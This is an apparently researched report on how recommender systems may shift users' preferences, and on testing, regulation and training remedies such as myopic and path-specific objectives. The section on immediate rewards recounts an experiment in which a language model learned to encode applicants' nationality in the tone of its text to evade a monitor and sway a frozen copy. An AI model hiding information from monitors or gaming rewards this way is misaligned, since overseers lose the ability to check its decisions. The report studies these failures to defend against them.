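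Simulations can include these effects. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reviews several simulations in which language-model users post, respond to one another and change whom they follow. Computing power may not be the main obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues report stable performance with up to 5 million queued simulation tasks. But each extra mechanism adds assumptions, and small errors in simulating a user's daily changes could accumulate over a simulated year.

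Real experiments have similar gaps, which is the best defence of simulation on this point. The field experiments on social media feeds lasted six months at most, and experiments that compare individuals can miss effects that spread between them. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) calls live experiments the gold standard but notes that their results may not hold when conditions change. A simulation can at least show which slow effects would matter if they existed, so that researchers know what to look for.

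### Ranking recommenders and certifying one as safe

Suppose a platform will accept an average shift towards gambling of at most 0.10. With real users, recommender A would cause a shift of 0.08 and recommender B a shift of 0.16. A simulator that halves every effect would predict 0.04 and 0.08. These predictions rank the recommenders correctly, but both are below the limit, so the platform would wrongly accept B as safe.

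To rank candidate recommenders, a simulator only needs its errors to affect them all similarly. Certifying a recommender also requires the simulator to get the size of the effect right, often for the most vulnerable users too. Simulated users who are too similar could give an accurate average while missing the few people a feed would harm.

Zerhoudi (2026) found in *SimEval-IR* that a simulator of web searchers can rank search systems well without being realistic. He compared four simulated searchers with real search sessions, then used the simulated searchers to rank ten search systems. In the table, a realism score of 0.5 means that a classifier could not tell simulated sessions from real ones, and higher scores mean that it could. Ranking agreement is 1 if the simulator's order matches the one from known relevance judgements and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

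| Simulated searcher | Realism (0.5 is best) | Ranking agreement (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks by position and relevance | 0.577 | 0.778 |
| Stops when satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| Clicks by position only | 0.747 | −0.067 |
| Imitates a language model's browsing | 0.804 | 0.956 |

The least realistic searcher produced the best ranking. Across 48 runs on two datasets, the classifier's score had almost no correlation with ranking agreement (0.09). Similarity in how far down the page people clicked was a better guide, with an absolute correlation of 0.43. The evidence is limited to four simulators and to artificial search systems that mixed correct rankings with noise, and the fourth searcher was a set of click rules rather than a language model. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that convincing simulated users necessarily make a good test.

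Bougie and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones in 55 past experiments on a food platform. They created a simulated user for each participant from information available before the experiment, then estimated how many pages people would visit under each recommendation strategy. Estimates from the ContextSim simulator had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those from three other simulators.

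The researchers then used the simulator to choose settings for the live recommender. People viewed 4.15 pages on average, compared with 3.21 under the original settings and 3.87 under settings chosen by *SimUSER*. The last two figures are identical to those in the earlier *SimUSER* paper, so the groups may not have run at the same time, and other changes could explain part of the gain. The experiments measured engagement, and a simulator that predicts page views well may still be poor at predicting how months of viewing those pages affect people.

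*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) says that success in simulation is not "carte blanche" for claims about the real world, but that simulations can be expected to catch many problems before release. At present, a good result with simulated users is not enough to show that a recommender is safe, but a bad one gives the platform a reason to delay release and investigate.

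### Forecasting a real experiment

To justify more trust, a simulator would have to predict how a new recommender changes real people before anyone knows the result. The 55 food experiments come close, but they were already over and did not measure preferences. A stronger validation could work as follows:

1. Fix the simulator and record its forecast, including the expected size of each change, the uncertainty and the differences between groups of users.
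2. Randomly assign real users to the old recommender or the new one.
3. Afterwards, show everyone the same slates and ask the same survey questions, so that differences in their answers reflect changes in the users and not in their feeds.
4. Compare the results with the forecast and with simple alternatives, such as predicting no change or repeating the average result of earlier experiments.

Step 4 matters because the average effects of feeds are small, so a simulator that always predicted no change would often be nearly right, yet useless for detecting manipulation. Detecting such small effects would also require large experiments. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, the size that Gauthier and colleagues found on X, and about 17,000 in each group for a shift of 0.03.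 Large platforms have enough users for this, but they would need to repeat the exercise for different kinds of recommender and as their users and content changed.

Some forecasts would remain untested, because a platform should not show people a feed it expects to harm them just to check a prediction. It could instead test whether the simulator correctly predicts growing interest in cookery or gardening, then use the simulator to forecast the effects of gambling videos. This assumes people come to like gambling in much the same way as they come to like gardening, which may be false for those most at risk.

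## What platforms test before release and what the law requires

Platforms test new recommenders before full release, mainly to learn whether people will use the service more. A new version usually has to perform well on logs of past user activity and then in a trial with a small share of users. Some platforms also keep a group of users on the old system for months after the release. A slow change in users' preferences can go undetected in all of these tests.

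### Replaying old logs

Offline replay estimates how a new recommender would have performed on past visits. In the simplest version, a platform records visits while its feed picks items at random. It then runs the new recommender on those visits, keeps the ones where the recommender's choice matches the item shown, and averages people's reactions to those items.

A platform that would rather not show people random items can use its ordinary logs and weight each reaction:

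estimated reward = average of (p_new / p_old) × reward

Here p_new and p_old are the chances that the new and old recommenders show the item. If the old recommender had a 20 per cent chance of showing a reader a sports story and the new one has a 60 per cent chance, her click on it counts three times.

This works well for one choice at a time, but preferences change over a long series of choices, and the weights multiply with each one. Ten such stories in a row would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so a few unusual readers would determine the result. Engineers can keep the weights small by correcting only for the latest choice or two, but the histories in the log still come from the old feed. The estimate then shows how today's readers would react to a new slate, but not how months of such slates would change them.

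### Trials on live users

In an A/B test, the platform gives the new recommender to a random share of users, perhaps 1 per cent, and compares them with a similar group on the old one. It looks at clicks, viewing time and return visits, and sometimes at complaints or survey answers. Random assignment lets the platform measure the new recommender's effect without a theory of how people choose.

These tests often last only days or weeks, so they can miss much of a change's effect. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) gave almost 35 million listeners of the radio service Pandora different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the adverts as a month-long experiment would have suggested. Their behaviour clearly took a long time to adjust, although adverts are different from recommendations, and giving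 up on a radio service is different from a change in taste.

A preference shift would still be hard to recognise in a longer test. If a feed makes a reader keener on sport, she clicks more, and the extra clicks count as a success. The two groups also see different slates, so a difference in clicks may come from the slates or from a change in users' preferences.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated these effects for search advertising. Google showed two groups of users different adverts for a while, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from the users, who had learned from the earlier adverts whether adverts were worth clicking on. Google used this work to justify halving the amount of advertising on mobile searches. Showing both groups the same recommendations at the end of a recommender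 trial would also separate the effects, though only a survey could show whether people welcomed the change.

### Keeping some users on the old system

An A/B test usually compares a new version with the one just before it, so it can miss a change that builds up over many releases. Suppose a platform makes 50 updates in a year, and each one raises interest in gambling videos by 0.005 standard deviations. A test would need about 630,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one such shift. Together the updates raise interest by 0.25 standard deviations, which a comparison with people who had received none of them could detect with about 250 people in each group.

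Those people are a long-term holdout group. They make slow changes easier to see, but they have also spent the year using a recommender, so comparing the groups shows only how the two systems' influence differs. Some people will also have left, and if the two feeds drive away different kinds of users, those who remain in each group are no longer comparable. By the time the platform has the result, nearly everyone else has been using the new system for a year.

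### Simulation or a live trial

Simulation can test how a recommender influences users before it is released. It can cover a simulated year in much less than a year, and it can show the same simulated person two different feeds from the same starting point, which is impossible with a real person. It can also test policies that would be wrong to try on people, such as showing more and more gambling videos to someone who is trying to stop gambling.

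Live trials can themselves harm users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook removed some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users, as Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether the users had been able to consent or opt out.

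The same experiment also supports live trials, because it measured how real people reacted. A platform can use simulation to reject the worst candidates and small live trials to check the rest.

### What companies have disclosed

*WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a large Facebook simulator whose bots act on the platform's real software but are isolated from real users. Some bots play scammers and others play their targets, so that engineers can look for weaknesses before scammers find them. The paper describes uses in reliability, privacy and "integrity" (the industry's word for enforcing a platform's rules), but it doesn't mention bots whose tastes change because of what the feed shows them.

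Other companies have simulated customers to improve their products. In *Virtual-Taobao* (2018), Shi, Yu and colleagues built artificial shoppers from the records of hundreds of millions of customers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. They trained a search engine on these shoppers, and in live tests it beat conventionally trained versions. The YouTube Music simulations that Hsu and colleagues reported were likewise meant to predict the service's own performance measures.

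The internal test closest to this subject took place in 2019, when a Facebook researcher created a fake account for "Carol Smith", a conservative mother from North Carolina. Within days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. The public learned of the test in 2021 from documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A fake account can show what a platform comes to recommend, but it can't show whether the recommendations change a user's views, because there is no real user behind it.

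As far as public records show, no platform tests its recommenders for preference shifts before release. Companies publish little about their internal tests, so some may do it privately.

### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the main duties for platforms in the EU. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users there.

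Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms, every year and before they deploy "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders affects these risks. The Act doesn't define a critical impact. Replacing a chronological feed with a personalised one would presumably qualify. A platform could argue that a new weight on replies does not, even though 50 such changes may have a large effect together.

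Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. It lists testing and adapting recommenders among the possible measures, but it doesn't make testing compulsory in every case or specify what a test should involve.

Under Article 40, regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and the Commission's 2025 rules on these requests list A/B test results as an example of such data. A researcher could therefore ask for the slates and choices that Carroll and colleagues' method needs, though the platform may object on grounds such as security or trade secrets. The article does not oblige platforms to run new tests for researchers. Access has also been a problem in practice. The Commission's case against TikTok,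 summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, includes preliminary findings from October 2025 about researchers' access to data.

None of these articles requires simulation or mentions manipulating users' preferences. Article 34 refers only to manipulation of the service, for example by fake accounts. Article 25 forbids interfaces that manipulate users, which applies more naturally to a misleading button than to the selection of posts. The Act's introductory recitals come closer, since they discuss addiction. The law firm Schjødt points out in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* that two of the Act's four categories of systemic risk concern behavioural addiction.

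These duties therefore cover a preference shift only if it contributes to one of the listed risks. If a feed drew people into gambling, the platform would have to assess whether this might harm their mental well-being, but even a large increase in their interest in football would probably raise no issue.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more direct about manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it, so in principle it could apply to a recommender that learned to manipulate by trial and error. A regulator would still have to establish that showing someone a series of ordinary posts was a manipulative technique.

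### What UK law requires

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is clearer about when a new assessment is required. Under sections 9 and 11, a service must carry out a further risk assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. The duty applies to smaller services as well as the largest ones, and the assessment must consider the service's algorithms.

The risks it covers are narrower. For adults, the assessment covers illegal content and crime, so it would not include a shift towards legal gambling videos. For children, it also covers legal content that could harm them, and features such as autoplay that affect how much they use the service.

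Ofcom, the regulator, says in its code of practice on illegal content that certain higher-risk services should collect safety data when they test recommenders on live users, to see whether a change exposes people to more illegal content. The measure applies only to services that already run such tests. Neither the UK Act nor the EU rules require simulation or mention changes in users' preferences.

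### Where enforcement stands

The European Commission has been investigating TikTok since February 2024 and Meta since May 2024, and in 2026 it published preliminary findings that cover the design of their recommenders. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, it said that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of the service, including the recommender.

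TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The company has also pointed to its safeguards for teenagers, which according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ include an automatic 60-minute screen-time setting and a guided meditation that interrupts the feed after 10 pm.

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. It wanted Meta to make their recommenders less driven by engagement, as Erkul Dayanç (2026) reported in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*.

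On 6 November, the Commission made a second finding against TikTok, a preliminary one about the "For You" feed itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the finding the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

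The loop the Commission describes doesn't depend on long-term training, since another sad video may be what the user is most likely to watch next. The Commission says viewing time currently outweighs a user's express choice to see less of something. Its proposed changes mostly concern what the feed responds to. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* lists them as relying more on users' stated preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, making controls easier to find and use, and regularly testing the algorithm.

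The evidence in TikTok's own risk report is far from a test of this kind. Isola (2026) examined the 2025 edition in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok uses "dispersion models" to break up runs of similar videos that its rules allow but that may cause problems if people watch them repeatedly. It rated the overall risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals don't show whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The report also gives little information about how often similar videos followed one another or whether they became more extreme.

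TikTok could measure that with test accounts like Carol Smith. The accounts would linger on sad videos, and TikTok would count how many similar videos it recommended next, with the dispersion models on and off. Finding out whether the videos changed what people wanted to watch would require one of the harder tests, using a simulator or a long live trial.

All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act also requires yearly independent audits, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating. KPMG said such an investigation prevented it from assessing TikTok's measures to protect minors, and Deloitte excluded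 seven risks from its audit of the shopping site Shein, partly over how Shein explains its recommenders and lets users change them.

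## Training only on immediate effects, and how long-term incentives return

Simulated tests and live trials are used to find out how a recommender changes people, while myopic training is meant to ensure that the recommender isn't rewarded for changing them.

### The argument and its hidden assumption

The case for myopic training has three steps:

1. A recommender profits from changing a user only later, when the changed user reacts to new slates.
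2. Myopic training, with the discount factor γ at zero, credits a slate only with the immediate reaction to it.
3. Training therefore never favours a slate because of how it changes the user.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use causal influence diagrams to prove a formal version of this for AI agents in general. An agent with ordinary long-term training has an incentive to control the present situation and reward and all later ones, while a myopic agent has an incentive to control only the present ones.

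Myopic training is attractive mainly because nobody has to define manipulation. The penalised training that Carroll and colleagues tested requires a standard for harmful changes and a forecast of how recommendations affect people. Myopic training requires neither, because it rewards a set of recommendations only for today's clicks, whether the set makes a reader more extreme or fond of jazz. Krueger and colleagues write that managing incentives can discourage a broad class of strategies, such as all those that rely on manipulating preferences, without anyone knowing exactly what the strategies are.

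But the third step follows from the first two only if nothing else in the training process rewards later results. Suppose that engineers train 20 versions of a feed with γ = 0, run each for a month on its own group of users, and keep the versions with the most clicks. A version that happened to make its users more inclined to click may be kept for that reason, even though training never credited any single slate with that effect.

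### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues study this problem under the name auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data a system encounters caused by the system's own behaviour. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the data shift because of the weather, not the predictor. A good collision alarm causes a shift itself, because drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. Preventing crashes is the alarm's purpose, so auto-induced shifts are not bad in themselves.

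A recommender can shift who uses the service, for instance when inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. It can also shift what a given person clicks on. If either shift would raise the system's score, the incentive to cause it is *present*.

The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would take up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Machine-learning engineers already routinely hide the incentive to memorise test answers by keeping the test data out of training. Myopic training is supposed to hide the benefit of influencing users in the same way.

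It is hard to tell from a learner's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive if its network is too small, it has too little data or it is unlucky. The researchers therefore built two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Playing against one's own past

The first test is a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but they do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

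| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. If the agent counts the next reward with discount factor γ, cooperating instead of defecting changes its total by γ − 1/2, so it gains by cooperating only when γ is above 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

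"Cooperate" is a confusing name for the behaviour that the designers don't want, which is giving up some reward now to create a situation that brings more reward later. A feed could face the same choice. Suppose that seeing a sport story raises a reader's chance of opening a politics story the next day from 30 to 45 per cent, and of opening a sport story from 25 to 40 per cent. Showing politics is always more likely to get a click that day. Yet a feed that cooperates by showing only sport gets a click 40 per cent of the time, while one that shows only politics gets a click 30 per cent of the time.

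The learner in the test can't see its previous move. Its policy is a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. With γ set to zero, it learns through REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when the reward after it is high.

### The same trap for a predictor

In the second test, the learner only makes predictions. In each round it predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current round is therefore zero for both.

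The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, in which case the first number is exactly zero. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round but removes σ² from it in the next, so it lowers the total over two rounds whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. A learner fails to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

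This is closer to how many recommenders work, since they learn to predict clicks. The learner has no explicit way to plan ahead, but its predictions still affect what it has to predict next.

### Adding an outer loop

On their own, the plain learners passed both tests and almost never revealed the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a technique that trains many learners side by side and selects among them. After every interval of T steps it does three things:

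- it ranks the learners by performance;
- it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth;
- it randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a learner changes at each step.

Each learner's own training is the inner loop, and selection among learners is the outer loop. Many outer loops choose only the settings, but population-based training also copies what successful learners have learned, so it can spread a behaviour directly.

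Learners in large populations often failed, even though the rewards and losses stayed the same and the inner loop of the reinforcement-learning test still had γ = 0. Failures became more common as the populations grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000 learners and as the intervals between selections shortened. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

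Long-term incentives can return when an outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner loop does. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of 100 AI stamp collectors. The inner loop updates each collector every 10 days, and every 50 days the outer loop replaces the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. A collector that spends its first 10 days on preparations gets no credit for them from the inner loop, but it may still have the most stamps by day 50, and the outer loop will then copy it.

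To test whether a longer period is enough to cause failure, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared when T was greater than 1 but not when T was 1, as this explanation predicts.

### How selection on a single reward can favour cooperation

Population-based training also caused failures when T was 1, and it always ranked learners only by their reward at the last step of the interval, so a longer period can't explain those failures.

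The researchers' second explanation is that a learner's present and past moves are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so its latest reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. A learner that always cooperates has a latest reward of 0, and one that always defects has a latest reward of −1/2. Ranking them by latest reward puts the cooperator ahead, although defecting would earn either of them more than cooperating at that step.

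They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until learner 1 switches to defection. There is no inner loop, and after every step the outer loop replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. The first two steps below come from the paper, and the rest follow from the payoff table.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 over learner 2 |
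| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 over learner 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over learner 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over learner 2 |

Defection earns the highest reward for two steps and spreads to one other learner. Once both defectors face the results of their own defection, the outer loop replaces them. No step in this process adds up rewards over time.

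### Myopic Q-learning without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. In this test, Q-learning with γ = 0 keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. It picks an action at random a tenth of the time and otherwise takes the one with the higher average.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, its average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would learn to defect. But an agent that has been cooperating for a while mostly records a reward of 0 for cooperating. When it tries defecting, it first gets 1/2, so defection looks better and it defects again. It then gets −1/2 each time, until the average for defection drops and the agent returns to cooperating.

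In three of the five runs that the paper shows in detail, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Both averages stayed close to −0.07. This fits the payoff table. An agent that cooperates on a share c of its moves earns (c − 1)/2 per step in the long run, so −0.07 corresponds to about 86 per cent cooperation.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the agents cooperated only when the researchers set them up to. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, but the researchers had set the starting state to cooperation and given each agent an artificial first memory of having defected and lost 1/2. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. But where cooperation took hold, it persisted even in runs of 50,000 steps.

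Related work makes the result less surprising. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that learners of this general kind can settle on a policy only if the actions it chooses are the best ones given that policy. Steady cooperation doesn't meet this condition in the unit test, because a single defection would earn more. This is consistent with the agents' constant switching. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), pairs of Q-learners with no memory of past play also came to cooperate in a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas, while switching randomly between cooperation and defection. However, that setting involves two agents affecting each other rather than one agent and its past self.

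A recommender could make the same mistake with the invented reader above. Suppose its logs come mostly from people who have seen only sport for weeks and people who have seen only politics. Sport will appear to get a click 40 per cent of the time and politics 30 per cent, so a myopic system that compares these averages will choose sport, although politics would get more clicks today from either group. The learner in the unit test cannot see the previous move, but a real recommender usually has the user's history and could compare people who saw the same thing yesterday. The risk is greatest when the history leaves out whatever made people more likely to click.

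### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run one copy of the environment for each learner and move every learner to the next copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy it has already used before the next selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner placed in that copy of the environment. Cooperating therefore helps a rival in the ranking. Swapping also breaks the link between a learner's present move and the previous move in its environment, because a different learner made the previous move.

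Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of the plain learners in both tests, and none of the Q-learning agents in the swapped runs became mostly cooperative. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

On a real platform, the closest equivalent would be to reassign users among competing versions of the feed at every visit. No version would then benefit much from the changes it had caused. But the platform could no longer tell which version had changed people, as it can in a long trial with fixed groups. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, but users of different versions may be friends and influence each other.

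### A simulated news site

The researchers next simulated a simple news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program draws a user, more often from the types that are more loyal to the site. The recommender predicts which article the user will click on and puts one type of article at the top. The user then clicks according to their type's interests. Other researchers later reused this simulation to test a different remedy.

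The top article raises or lowers the loyalty of users of her type in proportion to their interest in it, so the site can keep some types of user and lose others. It also slightly raises their interest in articles of its type, which represents the finding that repeated exposure makes a claim seem truer.

The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. In half of the trials, 20 recommenders learned side by side with no selection between them. In the other half, population-based training selected among them by accuracy every ten steps. The researchers ran 20 trials of each kind with matching random starts.

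Selection made the recommenders more accurate, and made them accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly all the audience. An audience like that is easy to predict, and ranking recommenders by accuracy can't distinguish one that predicts well from one whose users have become predictable.

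More accurate recommenders might cause more drift for other reasons, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those that had gone through selection caused more drift than the others above 60 per cent accuracy, and less below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive. If so, a test on an early, weak version could miss the problem.

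The simulation can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. The researchers built the drift into it, and even the recommenders without selection changed their users. The main finding is that selection adds to the drift. Under other settings, this held only if the starting audience was roughly uniform and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping had no significant effect on drift here when combined with population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because the audiences grow apart, so the best predictions for one become wrong for another. This problem doesn't arise in the unit tests, where all copies have the same best answer, so passing them is weak evidence that a safeguard will work on a recommender.

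### When the immediate reward depends on later results

Later results can return through the reward itself as well as through an outer loop. This happened in one of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model to handle loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow does so 70 per cent of the time.

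With ordinary long-term training, the first step gets credit for a correct decision in the second, and the model learned to pass on nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English woman than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were better than they could have been without knowing nationality. With myopic training on the same rewards, the model did about as well as it could have without knowing nationality. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the myopic model performed the same, but the performance of the model with long-term training fell sharply.

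They then kept the training myopic in form, but made the immediate reward for the first step depend on what happened next. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result counted as the reward for the rewriting. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its text, this time to influence the frozen copy.

The experiment involved no recommender, and the researchers designed the task to make cheating possible. But the lesson also applies to rewards that already include later engagement, such as Pinterest's. With such a reward, setting γ to zero would leave much of the long-term incentive in place.

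### Outer loops on real platforms

Platforms are now building automatic outer loops other than population-based training. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google has deployed at YouTube. Two agents based on language models do much of the work of improving the model that ranks videos. The first proposes changes to the model's learning method, network or reward, and checks them daily against logged data. The second picks the most promising changes for live trials and judges them by the company's main long-term metrics, which may take days or weeks to show an effect.

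The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, whereas engineers working by hand run about one to ten. One change the agents found was to add to the reward a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site. This raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent (interval 0.02 to 0.08). Other groups are automating the same work, and *RecHarness* (2026) lists three more systems from 2026, AgentX, EvoRec and NOVA.

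YouTube's ranking model uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of each ranking, so it isn't myopic. Making it myopic would not be enough to hide long-term incentives, because the second agent would still favour the reward definitions that did best on the long-term metrics. Human developers can do the same when they choose between versions.

This loop could be safer than population-based training because it selects settings and code and then trains new models, whereas population-based training copies the learned behaviour of successful models. But it can also rewrite the reward, so it could bring later results back into a reward that engineers had made myopic. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't measure whether any of the gains came from changes in users' preferences, and gains of a few hundredths of a per cent could easily come from better predictions.

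As far as published work shows, nobody has run the 2020 unit tests on a real recommender's training process. A platform could do so with little effort by replacing its users with the payoff table and keeping the rest of the process, including whatever selects between versions. A failure would be a clear warning that setting γ = 0 isn't making the whole process myopic.

The test would be harder to interpret if language models did the selecting. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, by one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, proposes trying the test on language models but reports no results. The test was designed to judge learning algorithms, so it isn't clear how to tell a finished model what its goal is. The model might also cooperate only because it is imitating people or agents in its training text. A suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is to use an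 invented language, which would make imitation a less likely explanation.

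## Removing only the incentive to change preferences

Myopic training ignores every later effect of a recommendation, including some that designers may want to count. An in-depth news report may get fewer clicks today than a quick story but bring the reader back tomorrow, and a myopic system is not rewarded for that return visit. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method that counts later rewards, except those that come from having changed the user's preferences.

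### Delicate states

The method divides an agent's environment into two parts. For the robust part, designers can write a reward they trust. For example, they may know exactly how much to penalize a recommender for the bandwidth its videos use. The other part is *delicate*, meaning both subtle and manipulable.

A state is *subtle* if it is hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are subtle because people disagree about which beliefs are better, and it might be wrong to build any ranking of them into software. A share price is subtle because rewarding a trading program for moving it could amount to illegal market manipulation. A system can have an incentive to change a subtle state even when the reward leaves that state out. For example, a reward that counts only clicks can create an incentive to change users' preferences.

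A state is *manipulable* if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are probably manipulable too, because someone trying to distort them could choose what to show each person.

Taking away the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives random handling and even being used as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes people type out a command before it deletes their work prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who means to delete it.

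Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves when influences push them in many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because an algorithm with no incentive to change opinions could have caused the shift in opinions that the experiment found. The shift was small, so beliefs may still be fairly stable on average, but the effect on a few people could have been larger. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is a matter of degree and is hard to prove, though one bad outcome can disprove it.

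### Scoring a choice without its effect on preferences

In a causal influence diagram, a recommendation can lead to a later reward along many chains of arrows. A path-specific objective leaves out the chains that pass through the delicate state and scores the recommendation on the rest. The designers pick a default action, written ā, and calculate

score of action a = expected value of U(a, π, Z_ā)

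Here U is the total reward, a is the action they are scoring, and π is the policy they expect the system to follow afterwards. Z_ā stands for the user's preferences at each later step as they would have been if the system had taken the default action. Ordinary long-term training uses Z_a instead, the preferences that would follow from the action itself. (The full definition also subtracts the reward of the default action, which doesn't affect how the actions rank.)

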